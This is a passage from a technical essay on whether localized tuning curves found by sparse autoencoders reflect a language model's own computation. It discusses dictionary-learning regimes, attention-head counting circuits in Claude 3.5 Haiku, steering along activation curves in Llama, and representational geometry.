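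The seven days on a flat circle show why this leads to overlapping tiles. Neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, and days two steps apart have −0.22. With $\alpha=0.5$, Tuesday and Wednesday should share units, and so should Wednesday and Thursday, but Tuesday and Thursday should not. Non-overlapping groups cannot satisfy all three conditions, but seven units can if each unit responds to one pair of neighbouring days and each day divides its response equally between two units. This arrangement lowers the total by about 17% more than grouping six of the days into three separate pairs does.

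For inputs spread continuously around a circle, Sengupta and colleagues give a solution in which the unit centred on $\varphi_0$ has the tuning curve

$$u(\varphi)=A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\varphi-\varphi_0)-\cos\psi\big)$$

This is the same truncated cosine that a ReLU latent has on a circle, with half-width $\psi$. They prove that it meets a necessary condition for an optimum, and their simulations with finite numbers of inputs converged on nearly the same shape. Substituting the curve into that condition gives the relationship between threshold and width, with $\psi$ in radians:

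$$\alpha=\frac{\cos\psi\,(\psi-\sin\psi\cos\psi)}{2\,(\sin\psi-\psi\cos\psi)}$$

A threshold of 0 gives a half-width of 90 degrees, 0.45 gives 60 degrees and 0.84 gives 30 degrees. The circle is the same in all three cases, so the differences in width come only from the threshold.

The solutions also appear for some less symmetric inputs. Sengupta and colleagues found tiles on spheres and on irregular curves, such as the outline of a rabbit. When trained on 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles, their method learned units that responded to overlapping ranges of viewing angle. When the inputs were heavily concentrated in some places, the overlaps disappeared and the units formed separate clusters. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta, 2026) adds a constraint that fixes the average overlap between the response to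 each input and the responses to all inputs, which gives the researcher another direct control over breadth. This method also tiled rings and irregular outlines.

Sparse autoencoders minimise a different quantity, so none of this proves anything about them, but the comparison helps identify what localized tuning requires. In *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019) explain that when responses can have either sign, minimising reconstruction error and matching similarities both find the subspace of greatest variance, whose coordinates vary along the whole manifold. Non-negative responses make localized solutions possible in both approaches, but the four-latent basis shows that they don't guarantee them.

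### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define three ways in which a dictionary can describe a manifold. In *subspace capture*, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Let $k_M$ be the embedding dimension of the manifold $M$. The dictionary captures $M$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a group $S$ of at most $k_M$ latents such that

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{x}\text{ on }M$$

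The other two are forms of tiling. In *shattering*, different parts of the manifold activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, much as different place cells fire in turn when an animal crosses a room. In *dilution*, the active sets overlap heavily and several latents cover each region redundantly, but no group of $k_M$ latents accounts for the whole manifold.

They also give a version of the definitions based on the signs of the Ising couplings $J_{ij}$, which are positive for latents that tend to be active together. For a group $G$, the *signed cohesion* is the average sign of the couplings:

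$$\rho(G)=\frac{2}{|G|\,(|G|-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ij})$$

| | Latents in the group | Latents active at one point | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k_M$ | all of them | close to +1 |
| Shattering | many more than $k_M$ | one or a few | close to −1 |
| Dilution | many more than $k_M$ | several, partly redundant | between the two |

To see which of these a dictionary learns, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, rescaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed each in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data vector was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these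 vectors, varying only the sparsity budget, the number of latents that may be active on one input, from 3 to 25.

They measured capture with a *restricted* $R^2$. For each shape, they picked the few latents whose decoder directions explained the most variance, set the rest to zero, and measured how well the remaining activations reconstructed that shape's contribution to the data. They also counted how many latents were active on at least a tenth of the shape, and measured how widely a typical latent's receptive field spread across it.

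Autoencoders trained on the same data showed all three regimes as the budget grew. With a low budget, the autoencoder split each shape among latents it also used for other shapes. With an intermediate budget, a compact group of latents spanned each shape's subspace. With a high budget, many redundant latents were active at every point, and individual latents became less specific. A researcher who plotted tuning curves from only one of these dictionaries could therefore reach any of three conclusions about the same data, depending on the budget.

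The low-budget regime resembles place cells less than the word "shattering" suggests. With a budget of 3 and four shapes in every vector, at least one shape can't have an active latent to itself, so latents have to respond to combinations of shapes. Bhalla and colleagues are also inconsistent about which budget gives the best capture. Restricted $R^2$ peaked near a budget of 4, while the Ising couplings separated the shapes most cleanly at budgets of 8 to 16. The higher range fits the definition of capture better. The shapes occupy between one and four dimensions each, about 2.6 on average, so capturing all four shapes in a vector takes about ten or eleven active latents, whereas a budget of 4 allows only one per shape.

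The benchmark also has more room per concept than a language model. By our count, the 48 subspaces need 126 of the 128 available dimensions, and the 512 latents leave about ten for each shape. A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. We therefore don't think the particular budgets apply to real models, but the benchmark shows that the budget alone can change the pattern of tuning.

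### What dictionaries for Llama have in common

Bhalla and colleagues applied the restricted test to the Llama 3.1-8B SAEs whose latents had localized tuning curves over the year variable. Reconstruction improved as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. A few principal components describe the same manifolds well, so the extra latents come from the dictionary rather than the geometry.

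Part of the surplus may come from the definition. Latents can't be negative, so two of them reach only the wedge between their decoder directions, and a circle centred on the origin needs at least three. The four-latent basis is a subspace description in any ordinary sense, but the definition allows only two latents. Its opposite latents are also never active together, so their couplings are strongly negative. The definition could therefore account for a factor of two, but Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the embedding dimension, which is too large a gap to explain this way.

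Their Llama results are also averaged over manifolds and SAE designs. They trained SAEs with budgets of 64, 128 and 256 active latents, but the average doesn't show whether changing the budget moves a Llama dictionary between regimes, as it did in the benchmark.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. One is that the absolute similarity between any two decoder directions must be below $1/(2k_M-1)$, which is one third for a flat circle. A dictionary that already has a tile for each day of the week breaks this condition, since neighbouring tiles have a similarity of 0.62. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing latents, and it does not establish whether training would lead to capture.

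Different SAEs agree on the layout of a manifold even though their latents don't match, and this agreement gives a better idea of what the method adds. Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs using *optimal transport*, which matches one set of items to another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. On random text, even the activations matched only slightly better than the decoder directions.

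Symmetry explains some of the mismatch. On an evenly sampled circle, rotating all of an SAE's tiles by 5 degrees leaves the loss exactly the same, so nothing in training determines where the peaks should be. A variable with a fixed starting point, such as the character count, does not have this symmetry.

However, accurate reconstruction nearly guarantees the agreement on the layout. The agreement shows that the coordinates come from the network's activations, but not that any particular way of dividing them into tiles does.

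### Random weights and single-value probes

Simple shapes leave out whatever a network's architecture contributes, so the natural control is an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Some tuning should appear in it for geometric reasons alone. Suppose the input traces a circle and feeds a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases. Each neuron's tuning curve is a truncated cosine with a half-width of 90 degrees, and it peaks in the direction of the neuron's weights. With enough neurons, the peaks cover the whole circle. To learn anything about the effect of training from a count of tuned neurons, we therefore need to compare it with the same count in an untrained network.

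A dictionary trained on this random layer would also have a curve to tile. When there are many neurons, the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs for two inputs an angle $\theta$ apart (in radians) approaches

$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

This falls smoothly from 1 at no separation to 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees, and the output vectors are nearly equal in length. The toy autoencoders tiled when vector length was constant, so we would expect localized latents here too, even though the layer is untrained.

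This argument assumes that the variable already reaches the network as a smooth curve. The days of the week reach a language model as separate tokens, and an untrained model gives each token an unrelated random vector, so Tuesday is no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. A dictionary could still assign one latent to each day, and a plot of their activations would show seven narrow peaks, but with no systematic overlap between neighbouring days. Seven days can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so an order inferred from chance overlaps would match the calendar about once in 360 attempts. For variables like this, ordered overlap is better evidence of learned structure than narrow peaks are.

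The character count is different, because a model has to add up token lengths to get it. In the small transformer that Chaudhari studied, the curve for the count appeared only as the model learned to predict line breaks. Before that, a dictionary would probably have had no curve to divide. Here, training the network produced the curve, regardless of what later divides it into ranges.

Training can also localize neurons when nothing in the objective rewards sparsity. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained small networks to tell apart two kinds of signal that differed in how far their correlations extended. Some neurons developed weights concentrated on a short stretch of the input. This happened with signals whose values clustered near two extremes, but not with Gaussian signals that had similar correlations. Lufkin and colleagues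 also predicted that networks would not develop localized weights on elliptical distributions, a broader class that includes Gaussians, and their simulations confirmed it.

These receptive fields cover part of the input, such as a region of an image, rather than a range of an abstract variable like the year, so the result applies only loosely to latents. But it shows that localization isn't a reliable sign of a sparsity penalty, which weakens the case for attributing localized latents to the dictionary.

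Classifiers raise the opposite problem, because a probe trained to detect one value is localized by construction. Its training rewards a high output at that value and a low output elsewhere. Suppose a classifier for the seven days reads the flat circle linearly, and a softmax turns its scores into probabilities:

$$P(j\mid\varphi)=\frac{e^{\,g\cos(\varphi-\varphi_j)}}{\sum_m e^{\,g\cos(\varphi-\varphi_m)}}$$

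Each score is a broad cosine wave, but with $g=4$ the probability of Wednesday is 69% on Wednesday, 15% on each of Tuesday and Thursday, and about 0.5% on each of Monday and Friday. A larger $g$ would narrow the peak further. The localized response curves of the 150-way classifier for Haiku's character count are therefore not independent evidence that the model has localized pieces. The curves' relative widths along the line are more informative, because the training target doesn't require the curves for larger counts to be wider.

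### What imposed pieces can still reveal

A decomposition can have arbitrary pieces and still capture real relationships between them. For example, a surveyor chooses how to divide a map into grid squares, but which towns lie in neighbouring squares reflects where the towns actually are.

Genkin, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019), in *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds*, used such relationships to spread labels from a few points to the rest. Their data were points on two interlocking arcs in a plane, which no straight line can separate. A first layer of 40 units tiled the arcs using non-negative similarity matching. Neighbouring tiles on the same arc overlapped, but no tile covered parts of both arcs. Genkin and colleagues then labelled one point on each arc, and a second layer attached each label to the tiles that covered the labelled point. Unlabelled points in the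 overlap with the next tile carried the label over to that tile, and this repeated along the whole arc. The network then classified the points on both arcs correctly.

The method had imposed the localized tiles, but their overlaps still showed which points are connected along an arc, which was the information the task required. Similarly, if latents for neighbouring temperatures overlap, those for distant temperatures don't, and the order stays the same across dictionaries, then the temperatures are arranged in that order in the activations themselves.

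Tuned latents also give a lower bound on the resolution of the model's representation. A latent's activation is a fixed function of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, so a family of latents can't contain more information about the variable than $\mathbf{x}$ does. If someone can use the latents to distinguish a count of 41 from a count of 42 on new text, then $\mathbf{x}$ distinguishes them too. But an encoder with sharp thresholds can discard differences present in $\mathbf{x}$, so broad or flat curves don't show that the model's own representation is coarse.

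None of this supports the strong claim that the network itself stores the variable in localized pieces. Order, adjacency and a minimum resolution are properties of the whole curve, so a set of principal components that reconstructs the curve equally well would preserve them without any localized tuning.

### What changes with the settings

The table lists the properties of a tuned family that a researcher can change by changing the dictionary, and those that the activations determine as long as the dictionary reconstructs the manifold well.

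| Property | Does it depend on the dictionary? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the curve | Yes: ReLU gives slopes, while JumpReLU and TopK can give cliffs | Geometry of the encoders |
| Number of latents active at once | Yes: it changes with the sparsity budget | Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark |
| Width | Largely, though it was stable across three crosscoder sizes in Haiku | Benchmark; similarity threshold |
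| Position of the peaks | Yes on an evenly sampled circle, less so for a variable with a fixed start | Symmetry; Haiku crosscoders |
| Localized tuning or a basis | On both: it also depends on how much the vectors vary in length | Toy circle and spheres |
| Order and adjacency of values | No | Agreement between SAEs for Llama |
| Minimum resolution of the activations | No | Latents can't add information |

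The widening of receptive fields at larger values is harder to attribute, because the greater frequency of small counts could have caused it in either the model or the dictionary. Sengupta and colleagues' experiments with bunched inputs show that uneven sampling can change tiles even when the underlying shape stays the same. A direct test would keep the language model fixed and train a second dictionary on text in which every count is equally common. If the widening disappeared, the first dictionary's training data would be the cause, and if it remained, the likelier cause would be the shape of the model's own curve.

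## Does the network compute with the pieces or with the whole curve?

A dictionary's settings partly determine its tuning curves, so evidence for the strong claim has to come from the network itself. Researchers can examine the network's weights, the activity of its parts, and the results of *interventions*, in which they change an activation vector while the model runs and record the effect on its output. Gurnee and colleagues used all three to study line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

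Much of their analysis uses one prompt, a passage about aluminum wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line stops after 42 characters, just before the word "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain. Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79.

They traced the stages of the computation with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active latents excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt. Latents for token lengths contribute to latents for the character count and the line width. These activate latents for the number of characters remaining, which combine with latents for the expected next word to predict the line break. An attribution graph's nodes are latents, so it describes the computation in pieces whether or not the network computes with pieces.

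### Building the count from steps

Haiku computes the count mainly with *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. For the current token, a head scores every token so far and converts the scores into shares of attention that sum to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the residual stream.

At the start of a line, the important heads in the first layer attend only to the last line break. After a few tokens, their attention moves to the recent text, at a point that varies by head. Gurnee and colleagues followed one head that starts to switch after about four tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. After the switch, its output favours a count of about 40, with a correction for recent tokens that are longer or shorter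 than average.

The output of each of these heads lies close to a single ray, and only their sum bends. If $a_h(n)$ is how far head $h$ has switched after $n$ tokens and $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the direction in which its output changes, the sum is roughly

$$\mathbf{x}(n)\approx\mathbf{x}_0+\sum_h a_h(n)\,\mathbf{v}_h$$

where $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the value at the start of the line. Suppose that three heads switch after 4, 8 and 12 tokens. As the line grows, the sum moves along $\mathbf{v}_1$, then $\mathbf{v}_2$, then $\mathbf{v}_3$, so its path has two corners even though each head moves in a straight line. Gradual switches turn the corners into bends.

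The formula has the same form as the decoder's sum in a sparse autoencoder, but its terms are part of the network itself, since attention shares can be read from the running model without a dictionary. So the network does assemble the count curve from pieces that respond to different parts of the line.

These pieces differ from the dictionary's count latents, which rise and then fall, because a head that has switched stays switched for the rest of the line. A rise and fall appears only in the difference between two heads. In the example, the first head has switched and the second has not between tokens 4 and 8, about 16 to 32 characters into the line.

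Gurnee and colleagues left the feedforward blocks out of this analysis because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much. The five most important heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. The second layer's heads work similarly, but they also use the first layer's estimate, and their outputs are already curved.

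In files that record changes to computer code, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a place where a count might sensibly restart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, and found that it drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, while the few that disrupted it badly mostly looked like code or delimiters. The disruption correlated with how much each sequence diverted the heads' attention. This is good evidence that the heads do the counting, though it doesn't show how later layers use the result.

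### Replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether later layers use the count curve by removing it from one early layer. They set the activations along the leading principal components of the 150 average vectors to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose substantially only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Such a result would be hard to interpret if the subspace also carried information other than the count. They argue that this is less of a concern here because the count is present on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its directions.

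The second experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the average vector at count $c$, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

They made this replacement at the last token of the aluminum prompt in three adjacent early layers, and made a matching one at the token before it. Varying $c$ changed whether the model predicted a line break, and replacing only the component within the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to produce this effect. Since the word needs ten characters, a model with an exact count would stop breaking the line once $c$ fell to 40. Haiku's estimate is typically off by about 5 characters, so the change should be gradual.

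This result is stronger than Bassi and Tomar's similar swap for indentation because it measures the model's own prediction rather than a classifier's accuracy. But the result would follow from either description. Replacing a count of 42 with 70 moves the vector along the curve, and it also switches off the latents for the 40s and switches on those for the 70s. The replacement shows where the model keeps the count, but not whether later layers treat it as one quantity or several.

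### Rotating one curve onto another

The next stage compares the count with the line width, which Haiku represents on line-break tokens as a second curve. An attention head does this with two weight matrices. One, $W_Q$, turns the current token's vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a *query*, and the other, $W_K$, turns an earlier token's vector $\mathbf{y}$ into a *key*. The score is their product:

$$s=(W_Q\,\mathbf{x})\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{y})$$

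A flat circle shows how this can detect the end of a line. Suppose that the count $i$ sits at the angle $\omega i$ on one circle and the width $k$ at $\omega k$ on another, and that the two matrices map both circles into the same plane. If $W_Q$ also turns the count circle by $\omega\varepsilon$, then

$$s=\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The score depends only on $k-i$, the number of characters remaining, and peaks when $\varepsilon$ of them remain, so one pair of matrices works for every line width. This wouldn't be possible if the count and the width were each a distance along a single direction, because the score would then be their product, which grows as either one grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

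Gurnee and colleagues found heads of this kind, which they call *boundary heads*. They represented each count with a weight vector from one classifier and each width with a weight vector from another. In the residual stream, each count vector was most similar to the width vector for the same number, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After multiplication by one boundary head's query and key weights, the maximum rose to about 1, and each count vector was most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern, so passing vectors through an attention head isn't enough to produce it.

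The same score has a description in pieces. Replacing $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ with their reconstructions and ignoring the offsets gives

$$s\approx\sum_i\sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x})\,g_j(\mathbf{y})\;(W_Q\,\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

where $g_j$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the activations and decoder directions of the width latents. On the prompt they traced, the most important pair was a latent for previous lines of 40–60 characters and a latent for counts of 35–50. If there were ten latents on each side, the head would have a table of 100 such weights.

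The evidence from this stage favours the view that the network computes with the whole curve. The table shows the large entries lining up in a slanting band, but only the rotation explains why they would. The rotation also explains why the head responds appropriately to counts that fall between the peaks of two latents.

The curve's shape also seems suited to the operation. A linear map generally can't slide a bent curve along itself, but it can if the curve is built from several circles, with the value advancing at a different rate around each. Rotating each circle by the right angle then moves all the points along the curve together. Gurnee and colleagues fitted Haiku's count curve with such circular components. These explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as that many directions can. The tuning curves of ten latents wouldn't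 show this property.

### Attention heads with tuning curves

The rotation acts on the whole curve but gives each boundary head a localized response. The single circle makes a broad peak. If one full turn covers 150 characters, the score is still 0.88 when the line end is 12 characters further away than $\varepsilon$. A six-dimensional curve can narrow the peak by combining three circles that make one, two and three turns over the same range. The average of their cosines at the same 12-character offset is 0.49. Converting the scores into shares of attention sharpens the peak further.

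Suppose the score $s$ is ten times this average and the other tokens have a total weight of $e^8$. The line break then receives a share $e^s/(e^s+e^8)$ of the attention. The table shows this share for two invented heads, A with $\varepsilon=11$ and B with $\varepsilon=5$.

| Characters remaining | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A to the line break | 64% | 88% | 64% | 4% |
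| Attention of head B to the line break | 88% | 64% | 4% | 0% |

Head A has a tuning curve for the characters remaining, and it responds equally to 5 and 17. Head B separates them.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much each of Haiku's boundary heads attends to the line break and found the same pattern of overlapping response curves, which peak at different distances from the end of the line. One head produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, and its output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Several layers have sets of heads like this, usually with about three heads each.

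After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues also used the geometric account to predict that there were others, because one head couldn't produce enough curvature in the output. They then found them. They also repeated the two interventions on the count of characters remaining. Removing the two-dimensional subspace raised the loss mainly on line breaks, and replacing the value within it changed the prediction for the aluminum prompt.

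Boundary heads are the best evidence that Haiku has localized tuning that no dictionary created. An attribution graph helped to find them, but their attention shares come from the running model, and their offsets are visible in the weights. Because the network has tuned units of its own, it is harder to dismiss tuned latents as a side effect of sparse training.

The boundary heads don't show that the network computes with these particular latents. The ten count latents describe the curve that the heads receive as input, but the heads are tuned to a different variable, the number of characters remaining. The boundary heads do activate latents for that variable, but the dictionary's training doesn't require one latent per head.

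Later layers also don't receive the heads' outputs separately, because the residual stream adds them together. Two coordinates account for 92% of the variance in the vectors for the number of characters remaining, and a linear readout would need more than two to weight three heads independently. The network therefore computes the comparison in pieces and passes on something close to a whole curve.

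### Deciding whether the word fits

At about 90% of the model's depth, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and both curves are only moderately bent. This lets a flat boundary separate words that fit from words that don't. If one coordinate rises with the space remaining and another with the length of the word, their difference shows whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. In about 91% of comparisons, a randomly chosen token followed by a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen token that wasn't.

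The latents at this stage are more specialised, with some active only when the next word is too long for the line and others only when it just fits. The flat boundary works without this division because it uses each curve's projection onto a single direction. But the researchers constructed the boundary themselves, so its accuracy doesn't show that Haiku's output weights use it. They also expect the full mechanism to be more complex, since many words consist of several tokens.

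### Moving along curves in Llama models

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether curves in Llama 3.1-8B affect its output. For temperature, they divided the range into five to ten bins and averaged the layer 19 activation vectors in each bin. They then took a sentence near the middle of the range and changed its vector in short straight steps from one average to the next. They recorded the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "warm", "hot" and similar words after the words "which is". These probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. They ran similar experiments on age, years, colours and days of the week.

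A short straight step between two points on a curve stays close to the curve. On a circle with seven equally spaced days, the midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday is 10% closer to the centre than the days are, while the midpoint between Wednesday and Saturday is 78% closer.

Bhalla and colleagues describe adding each target's offset from the overall mean to the original vector, without first subtracting the original value's own offset as Gurnee and colleagues did for the count. This makes the results for days harder to interpret. The missing subtraction hardly matters for a temperature near the mean, because its own offset is small. But the days lie on a circle around the mean, so following the description literally would put the vectors on a shifted copy of that circle.

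Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, compared steps along a curve with steps along a straight line. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activation vectors traced a smooth curve.

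They then tried to shift the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. One method moved the vector along the straight line towards the average for 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions became much more spread out than the original distribution. The other method followed a smooth path through the averages for the values in between, and it kept the spread much closer to the original.

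Classifiers for the different means showed a similar contrast. Adding the difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the predictions, whereas combining the weight vectors for the intermediate values in order preserved the spread, at least for means between 300 and 500. A classifier trained to separate two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve.

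These results are evidence against describing the mean with one global direction, but they don't show whether the network computes with the pieces or with the whole curve. A path through local averages follows the curve, and it also passes from one local piece to the next. Sarfati and colleagues stepped through the averages in the last layer, where little computation remains before the output, so the experiment tells us more about how the model converts vectors into probabilities than about how intermediate layers use a curve.

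### Adding with a rough sum and an exact last digit

Arithmetic provides a different kind of evidence for computing with broadly tuned pieces. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

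The estimate can be rough because the last digit narrows down the possible answers. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest the estimate is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead of 95. If the model works this way, some of its wrong answers should be off by exactly 10.

This shows how imprecise units can contribute to a precise answer. But the two pathways split the number into parts, as the decade and last-digit latents do for years in Llama, so this isn't coarse coding in Hinton's sense. Overlap between neighbouring units could still help produce the rough estimate. The evidence comes from tracing effects between latents, so the division into pieces again comes partly from the dictionary.

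A rotation could produce the same last digit. If the digits are placed on a circle at 36-degree intervals, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, and that this helix strongly affects addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add in a similar way to the rotation above, using a "Clock" algorithm that combines the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of the sum. The two accounts concern different models, so both could be right.

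A curve in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model computes by moving along it, though. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could add six by making a half-turn. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits decimal addition, rather than every 12.

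This limits what the interventions on curves can show. If the model reads August from the circle and writes February back to it but does the addition elsewhere, moving the vector around the circle could still change the answer. To show that a model computes with the curve, researchers need evidence like the boundary heads' weights, which perform the rotation.

### Changing a single latent

Users of sparse autoencoders often try to *steer* a model by raising the activation of one latent, which adds its decoder direction to the activation vector. Bhalla and colleagues note that this is often ineffective or unreliable. Their explanation is that when a latent describes only a local patch of a curve, raising its activation moves the vector off the curve instead of along it.

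The circle of days supports the geometric part of this claim. Suppose the vector points to Wednesday and has length one. Adding the decoder direction for Thursday at the same length gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long. Adding Saturday's direction instead gives a vector of length 0.45 that points between Thursday and Friday. Tripling the strength of Saturday's direction brings the result within 12 degrees of Saturday, but the vector is then more than twice its normal length.

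Finer tiling makes the problem worse for small changes. When neighbouring decoder directions are 51 degrees apart, raising the neighbouring latent slightly moves the vector somewhat more along the circle than outwards. When they are 15 degrees apart, the same change moves it nearly four times as far outwards as along the circle, so a user who raises the latent mostly lengthens the vector, even if the latent's label is accurate.

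Removing a latent also takes the vector off the curve. If only Wednesday's latent is active, setting it to zero leaves the vector at the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no day. If the vector lies between Wednesday and Thursday, removing Wednesday's contribution leaves it pointing exactly at Thursday but at little more than half the usual length. Lowering one latent while raising its neighbour keeps the vector close to the curve.

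The fact that steering moves the vector off the curve doesn't by itself explain why steering fails. If the vector's length reflects the model's confidence, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest for the count, a longer vector might act like a more confident estimate and do no harm. This would need to be tested by experiment. The interventions on curves described above all moved the vector between averages, within a subspace, or along classifiers' weight vectors. None changed one latent of a tuned family while leaving the rest alone.

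The temperature latents in Llama 3.1-8B would suit a direct test. Starting from a sentence about a mild day, a researcher could raise one latent at a range of strengths and record the probabilities of words such as "chilly" and "warm". For comparison, the researcher would make two other interventions, raising one latent while lowering its neighbour, and moving the vector the same distance along the average curve. If only the first intervention produced confused predictions, that would confirm Bhalla and colleagues' explanation.

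Testing the strong claim requires another comparison, because changing any latent also changes the vector. The researcher could repeat the experiment with directions halfway between those of neighbouring latents, or with latents from a second dictionary that divides the curve at other temperatures. If the model's later layers use the original pieces as separate units, raising one of those latents should have effects that the substitute directions lack, such as an abrupt change in the predictions at the boundary between two latents. If the later layers use the curve as a whole, the predictions should depend only on the vector's final position, regardless of which set of pieces the researcher used to move it.

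## What other descriptions fit, and what could decide between them?

Very different sets of tuning curves can fit the same activations. Researchers have described continuous variables in neural networks with waves, fixed subspaces, quadratic functions and families of probes. A good reconstruction is not enough to choose between these descriptions.

### One geometry, many sets of tuning curves

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain the problem for populations of neurons. They define the geometry of a population's responses by the distances between the response patterns for every pair of stimuli. Tuning curves determine these distances, but the distances don't determine the tuning curves. If $\mathbf{r}$ lists the responses of all the neurons, we can rotate and shift every pattern in the same way:

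$$\mathbf{r}'=Q\,\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{b},\qquad Q^{\top}Q=I$$

The distances between responses stay the same. For any linear readout $\mathbf{w}$ of the old responses, $Q\mathbf{w}$ gives the same result on the new ones, up to a constant. But the tuning curves can change completely.

Suppose that seven units respond to one day of the week each, with an activation of 1. One possible rotation, the Fourier transform, replaces them with a unit that has the same activation every day and six units that follow waves. These are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per week, another pair with two cycles and a third with three. Any two days are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in both codes. A later layer that has to respond on Wednesday alone can still do so by adding up the waves. If $\theta$ is the angle between a day and Wednesday on the circle, the sum

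$$\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{2}{7}\big(\cos\theta+\cos 2\theta+\cos 3\theta\big)$$

equals 1 on Wednesday and 0 on the other six days. So the wave units carry all the information that the one-day units did, although none of them is localized.

Measures of how well a population encodes a variable can't distinguish the two codes either. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the geometry determines the Fisher information if the noise is equally strong in every direction or researchers first rescale the responses to make it so. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) use the size, dimensionality and correlations of the response patterns to estimate how many neurons a linear decoder needs to read a variable to a given accuracy. They applied this method to recordings from macaques and found, without examining how single neurons were tuned, that the size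 and position of objects become easier to read at later stages of the visual system.

There is still a good reason to prefer the tuning curves of real neurons to rotations of them. Each neuron applies its own threshold before sending its output to other neurons, and thresholding does not commute with rotation. For example, two ReLU units with inputs of 1 and −1 have outputs of 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which the ReLUs leave unchanged. The two output vectors differ in length, so no later rotation can turn one into the other. However, Kriegeskorte and Wei regard the tuning curve as a descriptive tool, and warn that treating it as a mechanism draws attention away from the context and dynamics of the network.

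The residual stream has no thresholds of this kind. If we rotated the stream of Llama 3.1-8B and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would produce the same output, so no set of axes in the stream is special. (The model's normalisation step also scales each coordinate separately, but we can move that scaling into the next matrix before rotating.)

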